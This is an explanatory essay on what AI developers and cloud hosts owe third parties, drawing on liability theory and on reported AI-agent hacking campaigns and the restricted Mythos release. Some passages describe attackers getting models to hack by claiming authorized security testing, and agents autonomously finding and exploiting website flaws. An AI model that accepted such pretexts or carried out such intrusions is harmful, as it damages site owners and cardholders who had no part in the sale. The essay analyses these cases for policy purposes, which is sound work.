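# What AI developers and cloud hosts owe the public when they release powerful models

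## Who supplies a powerful model, and who can be harmed by it?

A powerful AI model usually reaches its users through several companies. One company trains the model, another may run it on its own computers, and a third may build it into a product. That product can also harm many people who never bought it. Business leaders, lawyers and governments disagree about what the companies owe them.

Executives at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in early December 2026 gave three different answers when asked who should pay for hacking done with the help of AI. According to the Reuters story in bdnews24 (2026), Steve Cahillane, chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" from those who create the models, but was unsure who should pay for the attacks. In CNA's *Scary pace of AI needs more intelligent oversight, less self-policing*, Cahillane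 also struggled to reconcile the fortunes that AI's builders are making with their warnings that AI might wipe out civilization. Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said she would feel "very responsible" if something happened to the 70 petabytes of data UPS holds. She thought AI companies' accountability should align with their responsibility, case by case. Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, called it a good question and likened it to asking whether computer manufacturers should be liable when people use their machines to cause harm, but did not elaborate.

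In reporting the exchange, Reuters pointed to a hacking campaign from earlier that fall. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, an October 2026 Reuters story published by NDTV, describes how Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a single hacker use AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) to target more than 1,200 websites. The agents got into the sites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. They appeared to use models from DeepSeek in China and Anthropic in the United States. Fagerland estimated that the campaign cost the hacker about $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere saw no indication that the intruder had reached sensitive information,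 and SharkNinja said its site held only product support material.

### Three meanings of "responsibility"

The speakers in New York were partly answering different questions. A moral duty is something a company ought to do for other people whether or not a law requires it. Tomé's remark about UPS's data was about this kind of duty. Legal liability is an obligation to pay for harm that has already happened, and enforcing it usually takes a lawsuit. A regulatory duty is an obligation to take precautions in advance, such as testing a model before release, and a regulator can penalize a company for neglecting it even if nobody has been harmed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was asking for regulation when he told the same conference that AI should have rules, as toys, aviation and shipping do.

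A company often has one of these obligations without another. It may owe the public some caution that no statute requires. It may follow every regulation and still lose a lawsuit, and some laws make a company pay without proof that it was at fault. Cahillane could therefore consistently demand more of developers while leaving open who should pay.

### One request, from the user to the model

Suppose a small software company sells a tool that checks websites for security holes. It built the tool on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which it buys through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Anthropic is the developer, AWS is the cloud host, and the software company is the deployer. A user enters a website's address, falsely claims to own the site, and asks the tool to find a way in.

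The deployer's software adds its own instructions to the request, perhaps with the results of an earlier scan, and sends it all over the internet to Bedrock, where the model runs on machines that AWS controls. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock documentation, AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, so the developer sees neither the customers' prompts nor the model's answers. Anthropic finished its part in this request before the user typed anything, but it can still set conditions. For its Claude Fable 5 models, Anthropic requires human review, and under AWS's *Data retention* policy AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself, without passing them to Anthropic. Claude's answer then goes back to the deployer's software, which may simply display it or, if the tool is an agent, act on it and start sending commands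 to the website.

If the software company had bought from Anthropic directly, the request would have gone to Anthropic's own service. Amazon might well have been involved anyway, because Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly in Amazon's data centers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reported this arrangement from the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing.

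Many real supply chains have more links. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps a network of about 9,700 organizations, using business relationships that an AI model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. In one entry, IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model. In another, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft. The map leaves out private deals, and individual entries need checking against their sources, but it is good evidence that a model can pass through several firms before anyone uses it.

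The knowledge needed to prevent harm is spread across the supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know best what they intend to do, but may know nothing about the model's weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it responsible for things it neither knows about nor controls. Microsoft, which has an interest in how that burden falls, paid for the research, but the paper's account of who knows what is hard to dispute. It also fits the example above. Anthropic could have tested Claude's hacking skills long beforehand, but only the deployer could have asked the user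 to prove they owned the site.

The EU's AI Act uses different names for some of these roles. A developer is a "provider", and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Act separates the provider of a model from the provider of a system built on it. A "deployer" under the Act is the organization that uses the finished system, though in the wider sense of the word the software company in the example is a deployer too.

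### Who has a contract, and who has none

The user has a contract with the deployer, and the deployer has one with AWS. When a business buys Claude through a cloud company, the cloud company bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, with which it has a separate agreement. The deployer also accepts Anthropic's terms. In an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who use Claude through AWS's Bedrock service or Google's equivalent acknowledge that Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platform. AWS tells customers in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that they are responsible for what they and their own users put into Bedrock and for what comes out.

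The owner of the website is a third party, someone who is affected by a model but has no contract with its developer, host or deployer. Reed and colleagues use "recipient" for the person at the end of the chain who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it.

Third parties appear in the contracts mostly as people who might sue. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern direct purchases, Anthropic will defend a customer against third-party claims that authorized use of the model infringed intellectual property. The customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims over use that broke Anthropic's usage policy, with an exception for Anthropic's own misconduct or violations of law. Apart from these promises, neither side can owe the other more than the customer's last 12 months of fees.

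Clauses like these determine which signatory bears a loss. They give the website owner no right to compensation, and they generally cannot remove a right the law provides, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The deployer's promise to cover Anthropic's losses is worth only as much as the deployer can pay, which may be very little for a small software company.

An outsider who wants compensation therefore has to rely on the general law. Legal experts have told Reuters that plaintiffs in the United States could sue the company that created a rogue agent, the company that deployed it or the company that suffered the breach, and that one incident could lead to claims against several of them. The breached company is both a victim and a possible defendant. Another of the hackers whom Fagerland observed stole a large amount of credit card data. When a hacker steals card details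 from a shop, the cardholders have dealt with the shop but may have had no dealings with the companies that supplied the AI.

### Where the model runs

"Hosting" covers three different businesses. One is compute rental, also called infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents machines and chooses what runs on them. Anthropic is such a customer and has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. There is no simple technical answer to how much a host can observe of what its customers are running.

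In a managed model service, the cloud company selects models, runs them and charges customers to use them over the internet. Amazon's Bedrock is one such service, and Google and Microsoft sell others. Unlike a company that only rents out machines, the host of a managed service has decided to offer a particular model to the public.

A model hub stores model files for others to download and run elsewhere. Hugging Face is the best-known example. The line between a hub and a managed service can blur because some hubs also run models. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, lists several hubs in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*: GitHub shares model components, Civitai lets visitors run models on its site, and Hugging Face does both.

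Some models run without an outside host. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that the user of computing infrastructure can also be its host, with a machine on its own premises. If someone downloads a model and runs it on a machine in their office, no cloud company can intervene.

### How widely the developer releases it

Whether anyone can run a model that way depends on whether and how the developer releases it. The main options range from keeping the model in-house to publishing its weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work.

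| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, sometimes a few outside testers | Change it or switch it off |
| Gated release | Customers whom the developer has approved | Withdraw approval from a customer, or end the release |
| Public paid service | Anyone who accepts the terms and pays | Suspend accounts, add safeguards, retire the model |
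| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Publish a new version, but not recall the old one |

A developer can move a model from one row to the next, for example by giving security teams early access before a general launch. A model can also fit two rows at once, because cloud companies sell access to open-weight models that anyone can download.

A developer gives up the most control when it releases a model's weights, because it can no longer cut off access. A developer that sells access can, and Anthropic reserves the right to suspend a customer whom it reasonably believes to be breaking its usage policy. Partnership on AI warns in the website version of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that developers will in effect be unable to shut down systems that others build from released weights. A license can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer has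 to find the violator and take legal action.

A model can harm strangers before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Reed and colleagues cite press coverage of an OpenAI agent's hacking that month as an example of conduct that would be criminal if a human did it.

### Companies with several roles at once

Google, Amazon and Microsoft host other companies' models, develop their own and invest in developers. Anthropic's stock market filing describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales through their clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Weise (2026), in *Tech’s biggest companies will see a giant payday from Anthropic’s IPO*, reported that Amazon and Google together owned more than a quarter of Anthropic's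 shares. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Amazon Partnership in Shift Away From Microsoft* (2026) reports that Amazon has also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 and announced seven models of its own in 2026, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

A large stake does not always bring control. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on the board, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported from the same filing. Amazon still has a financial interest in Anthropic's sales, both as a shareholder and as a seller of Claude.

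A company's role therefore depends on the transaction. When a customer uses Gemini, Google's own model, on Google's cloud, Google is both developer and host. When the customer uses Claude there, Google is the host and a part-owner of the developer. When Anthropic rents Google's chips to train the next Claude, Google supplies machines, a role closest to the computer manufacturer's in Vahdat's comparison.

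## Why would a company owe anything to people who are not its customers?

Customers of an AI company can protect themselves to some extent by comparing models, reading the terms, bargaining over the price or walking away. If someone uses the model to attack a website, the website's owner has none of these options, because the owner took no part in the sale. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the transaction an externality. Neither the seller nor the buyer has a financial reason to avoid it. Factory smoke is the usual example. Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist who developed the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), thought governments could correct the problem by taxing the harmful activity.

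In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase answered Pigou by arguing that a factory and its neighbors could reach an efficient arrangement themselves if bargaining cost nothing and the law had settled their respective rights. Coase knew that bargaining usually does cost something. For a powerful AI model, it is practically impossible, because the possible victims may number in the millions, most don't know they are at risk, and the developer cannot tell which of them to negotiate with.

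### A worked example

In an invented example, a company has a new model ready. If it releases the model now, it earns $100 million and its customers get $60 million of benefit beyond what they pay, but there is a 1% chance that criminals will use the model to do $20 billion of harm to outsiders. If the company first spends a few months on safeguards, its earnings fall to $70 million and its customers' benefit to $40 million, but the chance of that harm falls to 0.5%. The company can pay at most $5 billion in compensation.

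Multiplying the harm by its probability gives the expected harm, which is $200 million for release now and $100 million for release after a delay.

| Millions of dollars | Release now | Release after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company's earnings | 100 | 70 |
| Customers' benefit | 60 | 40 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | −200 | −100 |
| **Total for society** | **−40** | **+10** |
| Company's result if it pays up to $5 billion | 50 | 45 |
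| Company's result if it pays for all harm | −100 | −30 |

Delaying the release would make society as a whole $50 million better off but leave the company's owners $5 million worse off. This is true even if the law holds the company liable for all the harm, because the company cannot lose more than $5 billion. Its expected liability is $50 million if it releases now and $25 million if it waits, which leaves it with $50 million or $45 million, respectively.

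Three quarters of the possible harm has no effect on the company's choice, because the company could never pay for it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell found in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can judge the risk and charges careless companies more. But with a new model, the insurer and the company may both lack a good estimate of the odds of harm.

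A company rich enough to pay the full $20 billion would make the opposite mistake and release nothing, because it would expect to lose $100 million by releasing now and $30 million by releasing later. Society would then miss the $10 million gain from the delayed release. Full liability makes the company bear all of the harm, while $40 million of the benefit goes to its customers. In this example, a limit on liability between $6 billion and $14 billion would lead the company to choose the delay. Below $6 billion it earns more by releasing now, and above $14 billion neither release is profitable. No court or legislature would know those figures in a real case. A rule requiring the safeguards would also work here, since a company unable to pay the full $20 billion would still expect to make $45 million after the delay.

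### The $5,000 hacking campaign

The hacking campaign that Reuters linked to the executives' debate in New York is a real case of AI use harming outsiders. NorForge published the original research on October 19, 2026. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 20 Cairn control panels that users had left open to the internet. Cairn is free, open-source software that coordinates AI agents working on a shared problem. The open panels let Fagerland, the NorForge researcher, watch the attacks.

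Cairn works in a loop. The model reviews what it has confirmed so far, then chooses and carries out one action, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model judges that it has reached the goal, when it runs out of options, or when the operator stops it. According to Reuters' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, the hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. From September 25, the agents targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main application, so they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported tricking the server into running their commands.

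The $5,000 figure is Fagerland's estimate of what it cost to use the models. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese report, adds that NorForge had no actual usage data and left out the attacker's other expenses. The estimate does fit the other numbers. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), puts the average cost of a task at about $5, including failures, and *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* counts 1,139 attack projects in this group. At $5 each, the total would be about $5,700.

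It is less clear whose AI did the work. The panels listed a component called "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash". Fagerland inferred from this that the hacker was running a cheap DeepSeek model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* calls the combination very difficult to determine. If Fagerland is right, Anthropic supplied a tool for the campaign, but its model may have done none of the hacking.

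The hacker spent about $50 on AI for each successful break-in. The site owners had to find the intruder, repair the damage and work out what was missing, and nobody has published an estimate of what that cost them. Other campaigns affected people with even less connection to the sale of the AI. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes one, traced by Gambit Security, in which an attacker used Cairn and two similar programs to compromise at least 27 companies and steal more than 600,000 unexpired card records. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports another, in which Cairn logged access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union.

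Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks that investigated the attack on the union, concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more complex. The agents mostly exploited familiar flaws such as weak passwords and old bugs. Working hours used to limit how many targets one attacker could handle, but in this case one person or a small team attacked 19 organizations within two weeks. Patching and better passwords still help, so some of the responsibility stays with the companies that hold the data.

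### Would someone else have released it anyway?

Developers can reply that holding a model back achieves nothing if a competitor will soon release a similar one. Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, wrote in Persuasion (2026) that the leading companies all share this motive: "If I don't build it, someone else will."

More caution from an American developer sometimes makes no difference to the victims of an attack. It would not have helped the victims of the campaign that Unit 42 investigated, which ran entirely on Chinese models. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was used in 13 operations and two versions of DeepSeek V4 in 12. The attackers told the models that the work was authorized security testing, and neither company's models refused.

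On the economic argument, a company should answer for its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If a rival in the invented example is about to release an equally dangerous model, the chance of disaster will be 1% whatever the company does. A delay would then prevent no harm, but it would give up $50 million of benefit to the company and its customers, or less if some customers bought from the rival instead.

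That risk is zero only if the alternative is just as useful to criminals. The attackers in Unit 42's case appear to have compared models, and they switched from DeepSeek's Flash version to its Pro version for targets that had resisted. With a stronger model, they might have broken into more targets.

Every developer can also make the excuse that another will release a similar model anyway. If two companies each release a model because they expect the other to, both will be right, and the public will face a danger they could have prevented by both holding back. This is a good reason for a rule that binds all developers, but a weaker reason for one company to hold back alone.

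In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist named George who dislikes weapons research, but if he turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that other people's readiness to do the same thing doesn't remove it. On this view, a developer that supplies a dangerous tool is responsible for supplying it, even if refusing would have saved nobody.

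### Exposing people to risk without their consent

Even the delayed release in the example leaves outsiders with an expected loss of $100 million. The total for society is positive only because the company and its customers gain $110 million. A positive total does not show that it is acceptable for the people who gain to put the others at risk.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed by others to risks to their health or property. An absolute right of this kind would forbid driving, so Hansson allowed exceptions. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for instance, face some danger from delivery vans but also get deliveries.

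The legal theorist George Fletcher had made a related point about compensation in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally. A pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no similar danger to the pilot. Fletcher thought this imbalance gave them a claim to compensation if the plane fell on them. Cardholders are in much the same position as the people in the houses. They may use AI themselves, but they do not expose its developers to anything like the risk of card theft.

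Keeping a model from the public can also hurt the public, which complicates this argument. Timothée Lacroix, chief technology officer of the French developer Mistral, said at the New York conference that businesses need access to great tools to protect themselves from attacks. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America assigned 4,000 people to fix software flaws that leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos, had uncovered. The bank's depositors benefit from those repairs without dealing with Anthropic. In the invented example, releasing now becomes better for society if it benefits outsiders by over $50 million more than a delayed release would.

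A developer therefore has to compare the danger of releasing a model with the danger of waiting. But the benefits make the exposure fair, in Hansson's sense, only if they reach the people who bear the risk. A large bank can assign thousands of people to repairs, while a small online shop may face the new attackers without the new defenses. The objection is also a better argument for giving access to defenders than to everyone.

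No developer could ask millions of strangers for their consent one by one. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, suggests a partial substitute in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* of February 2026. The guidance says companies should consult the people their AI could affect, or those people's representatives, before making major decisions. The OECD concedes that a company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to do this for each one. Consultation is also weaker than consent, because the company can still go ahead if people object.

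### Does a company have a mandate to protect the public?

Milton Friedman made the best-known case against wider duties in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners and should generally make as much money for them as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends the company's money on a social goal, such as cutting pollution by more than the law requires or the company's own interests justify, is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees and deciding how to use the revenue. He considered those jobs for an elected government and thought executives had no special skill at them.

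In the worked example, an executive who followed this advice would release the model now unless the law or ethical custom demanded a delay. The release would gain the owners $5 million and cost everyone else $55 million. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman called such costs "neighborhood effects" and accepted them as a possible reason for government to act. On this view, governments write the rules and companies compete within them.

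R. Edward Freeman, a management scholar, offered the main alternative in *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984). He defined a company's stakeholders as everyone who can affect its objectives or is affected by its pursuit of them, and argued that managers should take account of them all. The book was largely about strategy. In a 1988 essay, William Evan and Freeman made the moral claim explicit, arguing that a company may not treat its stakeholders merely as means to its ends, so they should have a say in its direction. That essay concentrated on a narrower group of owners, managers, employees, customers, suppliers and the local community, which leaves out a cardholder on another continent who would fit the 1984 definition.

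The wide definition of a stakeholder makes it hard to hold managers to account, because managers who answer to everyone can defend almost any decision. The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that stakeholder theory does not explain how managers should trade one group's interests against another's. An AI developer could justify whatever it already planned to do by citing security teams who want a model released and patients who hope it will speed up medical research, or small businesses who want it delayed.

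Friedman's objection is strong against companies that choose their own public causes, but weaker against a duty to avoid harming strangers, which is arguably part of the ethical custom he told executives to respect. A company that tests its product for dangers is taking care over its own conduct, like a builder who fences off a hole. Friedman's pollution example does object to some harm reduction. But defending that example depends on governments having set adequate rules, and a company that works to keep the rules weak cannot fairly defend itself by saying it follows them. Guirado says that AI companies have been paying for political campaigns against such rules.

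Somebody still has to decide how much risk to the public is acceptable, and a company has no more mandate to choose a high level than a low one. Guirado objects that Anthropic, which restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, made that decision alone. Selling Mythos to everyone would have been just as unilateral. Guirado wants independent testing before release, public reporting of risks and legal responsibility for foreseeable harm. Friedman could consistently accept such rules if a legislature made them. Until one does, the developer has to choose, and its lack of a mandate is no particular reason to release the model.

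### Many suppliers and one hacker

Another difficulty is that many people contribute to the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about this "problem of many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all played some part. Nissenbaum warned that in such cases each contributor can point to another, and the victims may find nobody who will answer for what happened. Nissenbaum wanted clearer standards of care in computing, so that people could tell whether a contributor had been careless or just unlucky.

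The $5,000 campaign involved at least the hacker, the author of Cairn, DeepSeek, whoever ran the DeepSeek model, probably Anthropic, and the companies whose websites had security flaws. Unlike in the Therac-25 case, one of those involved meant to do harm. The natural objection is that the hacker is the wrongdoer and the suppliers are not. Cairn's author argued this on X, writing that the program was never a hacking tool and that using it as one is "entirely up to the user". Amin Vahdat's comparison with computer manufacturers supports the same conclusion.

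The hacker deserves most of the blame, but that does not excuse a careless supplier. A locksmith who teaches lock-picking to anyone who asks can be careless even though the burglar is fully guilty. Whether the supplier is also to blame depends on how foreseeable the misuse was, how much its product contributed and whether it could have prevented the misuse at a reasonable cost. Courts have their own tests for these questions.

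An AI agent differs from an ordinary computer, which runs whatever attack its owner already knows how to carry out. Fagerland's hacker wrote a few lines and left the agents to find the weaknesses, choose the methods and correct their own mistakes for most of a day. The product supplied skill and labor that the hacker would otherwise have had to learn or hire. Vahdat's comparison fits better when a company only rents out machines and knows little about what runs on them.

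Suppliers also differ in what they know. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* argues that developers have a unique view of how their models behave in the world, and so have a responsibility to document the effects and share what they learn. This argument is persuasive when a developer sells access directly. It is less persuasive when a cloud host keeps customers' prompts from the developer, or when people run downloaded models on their own machines and the developer, like Cairn's author, has no customer accounts to suspend.

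### The UN and OECD standards

When several companies are involved in a harm, international business standards base each company's responsibility on how closely it is involved. Under the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms through their own activities. They should also try to prevent harms directly linked to their products or services through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to them. These responsibilities apply whether or not the local government enforces human rights law. Governments endorsed this standard, so companies did not have to invent it, which partly answers the complaint that they lack a mandate.

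The OECD's guidance applies the same test to AI and extends beyond human rights. It covers developers, businesses that use AI, and suppliers of inputs, including cloud companies and other providers of computing power. What a company should do depends on its involvement, as the OECD explains:

| Involvement | What it means | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred |
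| Contributing | The company substantially helps, enables or encourages someone else to cause the harm, or causes it jointly with others | Stop contributing, remedy its share, and press its business partners to reduce the remaining risk |
| Directly linked | A business partner causes the harm, and the harm is connected to the company's products, services or operations | Use its influence to get the partner to prevent or reduce the harm |

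In one OECD scenario, a company sells monitoring software that can flag workers who are tired or who criticize their employer. A buyer with a poor record uses it to identify and dismiss people organizing a union. The seller has contributed to the harm, because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning. If a university obtains the same software for a productivity study and then secretly uses it to monitor its own staff, the seller has not substantially facilitated the harm, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect this.

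A developer whose ordinary-looking customer turns out to be a hacker resembles the seller in the university case. But the OECD also tells companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a company that stays linked to a harm without trying to reduce it may, over time, come to contribute to it. By late November 2026, four security companies had documented attacks with Cairn within about two months. If a developer learns from such reports how criminals are using its agents and changes nothing, it will find it much harder to argue that the next attack was unforeseeable.

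The test requires a lot of judgment. The OECD excludes "minor or trivial contributions" but does not say how much help is substantial, so two companies could reach different answers about the same model. The test also relies heavily on a company's influence over its business partners, and a developer has little influence over someone who downloads an open-weight model anonymously.

The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD keeps it separate from legal liability. Anyone can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government runs to promote the OECD's standards for multinational companies. These offices offer mediation, publish a final statement and can make recommendations. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, says in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance fails to identify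 many of AI's risks to people and the environment. It still considers the guidance useful. A cardholder could use the guidance to argue that a developer should have done more, but would need a court to make the developer pay.

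## What does a duty to the public require when deciding whether and how to release a model?

A court considers a release only after harm has occurred, but the developer has to decide beforehand, without figures as exact as those in the invented example. It can still work through narrower questions with its staff and outside testers, and the answers often support a particular form of release rather than a plain yes or no.

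### Working through the decision

The developer first has to find out what the model can do, including things nobody set out to teach it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced the Claude Mythos Preview model, traced the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. A tester who looked only at intended uses could have missed that ability. Testers also need to try a model with its safeguards off, because some attackers will find a way around them.

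Next, the developer works out who would gain from the release and who might get hurt, including strangers in both groups. It then estimates the marginal risk, meaning the danger the model would add to what already exists. A model that finds only flaws that free tools can already find adds little danger, even if a demonstration of it looks alarming.

It also matters whether the developer can reverse the release. It cannot once people have downloaded the weights, and even shutting down a paid service will not recover data that a thief has already copied. A developer that is unsure has a reason to start with limited access, because it can widen access later but may be unable to narrow it. Waiting has drawbacks too, so this reason is weaker if nobody is learning or fixing anything in the meantime.

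Finally, the developer asks whether defenders could prepare if they had the model first. With software they often can, because a programmer who finds a flaw before attackers do can fix it. Other dangers can't be fixed this way. For example, giving hospitals a model a few months early would do little to protect the public from someone using it to design a virus.

### Marginal risk since 2024

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about open-weight models, which some policymakers wanted to restrict. Their procedure has six steps:

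1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how large that risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies against these steps and found that most had skipped some, so the research could not establish how much risk open models added. In their own two worked examples, they judged the added risk low for hacking and considerable for fake intimate images of real people. The judgment about hacking dates from a time when models could not break into systems by themselves, but the method has lasted longer. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, used it in a report that recommended monitoring open-weight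 models rather than restricting them.

Developers now apply similar reasoning to models of every kind. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 described "uplift" as help in causing serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

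That provision illustrates a weakness of the method, which is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of a disastrous attack by a tenth of a percentage point, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, although together they have added a full point. A developer should therefore consider the total increase as well as its own addition.

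The older practice of releasing a model in stages is one way to gather the missing evidence. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator advanced for its time, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first and larger ones in May and August. Two researchers from Brown University also published their own replica in August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave outsiders nine months to study the problem, but nobody can tell whether it prevented any harm.

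### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

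Programmers had fixed these examples by the time of the announcement, but Anthropic disclosed that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. This was the best reason for holding the model back. If Anthropic had released it that day, any customer could have used it to search for thousands of unpatched flaws.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers often cannot pay for security work. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million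 tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, which protects users who have no connection with Anthropic. By early June the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

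Finding flaws turned out to be faster than fixing them. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching what the models had found. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. Giving defenders a head start protects the public only to the extent that they use it to install repairs, so a developer that gives them one should also help with the repairs. Anthropic moved in this direction in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

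The restrictions failed early. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. The group had reportedly used the model regularly, but not for attacks.

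David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also asserted that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of the first intrusion. His more general point is sound, because every partner that Anthropic adds helps more defenders but also gives an intruder another way in. A gated release therefore carries some of the risk of a public one, and the developer has to plan for a leak.

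### One model, released in two ways

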